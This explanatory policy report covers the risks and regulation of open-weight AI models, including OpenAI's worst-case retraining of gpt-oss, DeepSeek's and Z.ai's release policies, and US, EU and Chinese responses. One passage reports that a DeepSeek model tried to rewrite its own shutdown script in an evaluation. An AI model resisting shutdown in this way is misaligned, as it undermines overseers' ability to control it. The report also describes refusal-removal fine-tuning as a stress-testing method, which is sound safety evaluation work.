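When OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse, it assumed that attackers would succeed in retraining the model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then retrained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best internal methods.

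OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. It also trained versions to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and at cybersecurity, using 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The biology version improved considerably but still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. It beat o3 by one point on the fourth. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

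Retraining hardly improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. That was reassuring in 2025, but it also meant the danger could rise as developers made models better at long tasks of any kind.

These results, which helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights, are better evidence than a count of how often the original model refuses. However, Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But a determined attacker might get further than they did, because they did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their training data was also limited and their tools were simple, and both can improve after a release.

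A developer can use a test like this to decide whether to publish a model, but the test does not make the model safer. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models could eventually reach the High level. A developer would then need a safeguard that lasts, or a reason to believe society could cope with the model.

### Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about a model can begin with a few selected testers, then sell access through its own service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens.

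Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, two weeks after it announced the model. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it used the time for extra safety tests. The licence also requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review before they offer the model to others. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

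The delay did not produce lasting safeguards. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but these do not come with the weights. It had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but this training did not prevent the tests by Fasano and colleagues or the Firefox attacks.

A staged release suits cybersecurity better than biology, where defences take longer to build, but two weeks is very little time even to fix software.

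Developers can also keep part of a model permanently private. They could publish a filtered version and offer an unfiltered one only to trusted users, such as approved biologists. Or they could publish most of the weights and run the remaining layers on their own computers, so every request has to pass through those computers. Splitting the model this way slows it down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if they make up a small part of it. The simplest option is to keep the whole model closed, as Meta and OpenAI do with their strongest models.

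### What developers do before they publish weights

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular language models released in 2025, one from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads. They looked for five safety measures:

| Measure | Developers that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | None |
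| Testing the model after harmful retraining | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Staged release | None |
| Ways to identify or trace copies | None |

The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five, and Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had at most three sentences on data. Developers may have done more than they reported. But some of the six that mentioned data described examples for later safety training, which is unlikely to protect a model as well as filtering the original training text.

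Chinese developers have since become more explicit. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It recommends that developers try retraining a model to cause harm before release and judge it by the worst result. It advises them to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because they cannot monitor or withdraw it after release. If the remaining risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, the framework recommends releasing the model in stages or limiting access. If the risk is unacceptable, it recommends not publishing the weights. The framework does not report how any particular model performed.

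DeepSeek published a policy for its own releases on 3 December. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area:

| Level | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
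|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis and precautions, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Analysis showing a margin of safety, and approval by the committee |

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

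*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them. Switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so this is a weaker test than retraining the model, as OpenAI did.

Assigning these levels also takes much judgement. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws but below both at exploiting them. Under DeepSeek's rules, GLM-5.3 could be L3 by one measure and L2 by the other. The comparison with the strongest open model also shifts with each release, so small increases in risk can add up.

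DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts when necessary. The company says each model's documentation will list the risks it assessed and explain why it published the weights, but it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders can test the weights themselves, but only after release.

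## What can governments do about released weights?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can still regulate companies and punish criminals, but they cannot recall the copies. The European Union puts most duties on developers and exempts some open models from some of those duties. In 2026 the US government considered restricting Chinese open models, but by early December it had not imposed a general ban.

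### Where the law can act

| Who the law applies to | What it can require | What still works once copies are widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tests, delays or no publication | Control over the next model only |
| Sites that distribute weights | Removing files | Makes copies harder to find |
| Hosts | Monitoring, filtering, closing accounts | Most of it, for models too large to run privately |
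| Companies and agencies that use models | Avoiding or disclosing certain models | Most of it, for organisations that obey the law |
| The person who causes harm | Punishment and compensation | All of it, if the authorities can find and reach the person |

Only rules for developers can keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands. A government could require the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss and forbid publication if the model fails. But it can do little to stop foreign developers from publishing weights that people in its own country can download.

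Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a file quickly, but people who have saved it can post it elsewhere, as they did with LLaMA. Removal makes most sense for models with no legitimate use. In February 2025, the UK government announced plans to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. A similar ban on a general model would mostly affect people using it lawfully.

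Hosts have more control, because they can see what customers ask for. A law could make a host pay for damage if it failed to take reasonable precautions, such as investigating an account that attacks hundreds of systems. This would give hosts a reason to block work like the Firefox attacks, but it would do little about small models, which attackers can run without a host. Strict liability might also lead hosts to block security researchers, as commercial filters did when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems.

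It is unclear how far existing law makes hosts liable. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over material that other people post. A site that only stores weights has a stronger claim to this protection than a host whose computers generate the harmful text. EU law generally protects a storage service if it did not know about illegal material and removes it promptly after finding out. But a file of weights is rarely illegal in itself, even if someone later uses it to commit a crime.

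Laws against hacking and fraud apply whichever model the criminal used, so the spread of weights doesn't weaken them. But governments can enforce them only after the harm is done, and often can't enforce them against people in other countries.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives every developer of a general-purpose model four basic duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for regulators.
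2. Give documentation to companies that build on the model.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, alter and share the model. Exempt developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a data summary.

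A model that poses "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest the presumption. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. These duties are hard to apply to open models, because protecting weights from theft achieves nothing after publication and a developer cannot monitor incidents on other people's computers. Most of the work therefore has to happen before release.

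Kimi K3 probably fails to qualify for the exemption on both grounds. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. K3 and Muse Spark Open require large hosts to obtain such a licence, unlike DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.

Moonshot could not have solved the problem by choosing a looser licence, because K3 is probably also above the computing threshold. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token, a model that uses 104 billion weights per token reaches 10²⁵ operations after

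10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that training the earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Since K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token, that implies about 30 trillion training tokens. K3 would have needed only about half as many to cross the threshold. The licence therefore matters mainly for models smaller than K3.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the EU market. Such an order could stop Moonshot from serving European customers or offering the files there, but it would not delete a copy on a German company's server. Someone who removes the safeguards does not usually take on the developer's duties either, because under the guidelines a person who alters a model normally becomes its new provider only if the alteration takes more than a third of the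 original training computation. Removing refusals takes far less.

### US policy before Kimi K3

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered the year before. The department concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, decide in advance what evidence would justify action, and be ready to restrict weights if that evidence appeared. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before it took effect, and in July published an AI plan that encouraged American companies to release open models.

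American politicians were already treating Chinese models differently. In June 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chair and senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies such as DeepSeek without special approval, MeriTalk reported. In April 2026 Moolenaar's committee and the House homeland security committee began investigating American companies that used Chinese open models. One was Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and built its Composer 2 model from a version of the Chinese model Kimi, according to Slashdot.

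The administration has much more control over a closed American model than over downloaded weights. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, as Potkin (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted its controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. An order to Moonshot could not switch off copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

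### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later Axios reported that the release had revived earlier efforts within the administration to keep American companies from using Chinese open models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI. Washington Has a Different Plan* (2026) summarises the options that officials had considered, which stopped short of an outright ban:

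- putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist;
- restricting government purchases;
- issuing cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using the models.

Blacklisting a company restricts exports to it but does not restrict downloads from it, so ChinaTechNews.com overstates the effect when it describes a blacklisting as a way to block American access to a laboratory's technology. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already blacklisted when it published GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download the model. Blacklisting might deter an American host from negotiating a licence with Moonshot, but it would not make existing copies illegal.

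The Commerce Department can also prohibit dealings in foreign software that it considers a security threat, which comes closer to a ban. It used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. The power rests on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials", and courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Nobody knows whether they would also apply it to free weights.

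On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban and argued for embracing Chinese AI, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

The open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" appeared two days later. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

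Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories admitted open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and repair flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Willison thought the signatories' worry about government limits was reasonable after what had happened to Fable.

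The signatories were defending an American open ecosystem and did not specifically ask the government to protect Chinese models. A company could therefore sign the letter and still support a ban on using Kimi in military systems.

Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. Any later ban would have had to deal with copies already in the country. Before the release, Uko (2026) warned in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models following Kimi* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

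### Purchasing rules instead of a general ban

No general ban followed. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any Chinese laboratory over distillation either. Zhou also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that companies' own defences against distillation could reduce the need for government intervention.

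Congress focused on the government's own purchases. On 1 October Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act. It would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company that built its product on Qwen could lose its government customers even if it ran the model entirely on American computers. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

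The Senate's version of the annual defence bill has a similar rule for the Defense Department. Section 1651 names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. It also covers models derived from theirs by fine-tuning, quantization, merging or distillation, so a supplier could not avoid the rule by renaming Qwen. In mid-October only a Senate committee had approved this version, while the full House had passed its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The rule was not yet law on 3 December, since Congress was still weighing chip controls for the bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026).

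Suppliers would find the rule on derivatives hard to follow because many models are derived from Qwen, and a company may not know that a model it downloaded was trained on Qwen's output. One remedy is an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components in a product. An amendment to the defence bill proposed in June (House Committee on Rules, 2026) would require military contractors to supply one. The list's reliability would depend on the records kept by the people who made each component.

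In November the two House committees published the results of their investigation. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing the models systematically, and setting up a programme to build American open models (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, 2026). Congress had been working on a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones since at least September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

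On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that companies across the economy benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Could China stop publishing weights?

The Chinese government could cut off foreign access to new Chinese models far more effectively than the US government can block them. Potkin reported on 7 July that China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and Potkin's sources did not know whether they would take effect.

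At a discussion in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a three-tier system. Developers of basic open tools would only have to register them, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or within China. An official journal of China's highest court published a summary, which shows that the idea has some standing but does not make it policy.

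In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Open releases help Chinese companies reach users they lack the chips to serve. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to stop these releases, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change the government's policy.

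It had not done so by early December. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro the month before, and in its new release policy DeepSeek assumes that it can publish more models if they pass its own review.

### Is the problem openness or Chinese origin?

The American debate often combines objections to open weights with objections to China. One way to separate them is to ask whether a concern would remain if an American company had published the same weights.

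| Concern | Would it remain? |
|---|---|
| Criminals can remove the safeguards | Yes |
| Nobody can recall the copies | Yes |
| The model may have hidden flaws or behaviour | Yes, but US law could reach the developer |
| The model may follow Chinese censorship rules | No |
| Users depend on a rival state for the next version | No |
| User data goes to China | No, and it does not arise when people run the weights themselves |

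The argument about dependence rests on experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) notes that Congress was warned about them in 2012 but later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment from American networks. The committee's chairman and Moolenaar argue that models could be a worse problem, because people can rename and alter them until nobody knows where they came from.

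Models are harder to trace than radio masts, but replacing one is often much easier because it involves no physical equipment. Customers of Vercel's service already change models every few months. China could withhold the next model, but it could not switch off copies that American companies have saved. The case for restrictions is therefore strongest where a hidden flaw would do great damage and replacement is slow, such as in military systems and power grids.

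Restrictions on American users do much less about misuse. The committee cites reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A US purchasing rule would not have stopped that attacker, and neither would an American replacement for DeepSeek, unless it were better protected and so much better at the work that attackers preferred it. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to develop safer open models so that it does not leave open-weight development to China. That could at least reduce dependence on Chinese models and give law-abiding companies a safer choice.

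### Who gains from each rule?

A general ban on Chinese models would help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by removing many of their cheapest competitors. It would hurt hosts that sell those models and start-ups that build on them. The Chinese state magazine Beijing Review makes this argument about start-ups in 李 (2026), *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the*. China has an obvious interest in the argument, but the price differences are real.

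Anthropic did not sign the open letter. This fits both its commercial interests, since it sells only closed models, and its long-standing concern about misuse. The two motives are hard to separate. OpenAI and Google also earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but both signed. They publish some weights, so a general rule against open weights would affect them too.

American developers of open models would gain the most from purchasing rules aimed at China. One of them, Reflection AI, released its first model in October, called Beam, which has 501 billion weights. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company. Nvidia gains if agencies replace Qwen with Beam, but it also gains when other customers run Qwen on its chips. It therefore has good reason to support American open models while opposing a ban on Chinese ones.

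Holding hosts liable would favour Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can afford lawyers and monitoring teams, over smaller hosts that compete on price. Compulsory tests before release would take up a larger share of a small laboratory's budget than of Meta's. Lawmakers could reduce both effects by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

Open developers would gain most from a "safe harbor", a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes one for open weights in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Requiring serious testing would give developers a reason to do it, but if the conditions were easy to meet, victims would bear more of the losses from misuse, because they could no longer sue the developer and might never find the attacker.
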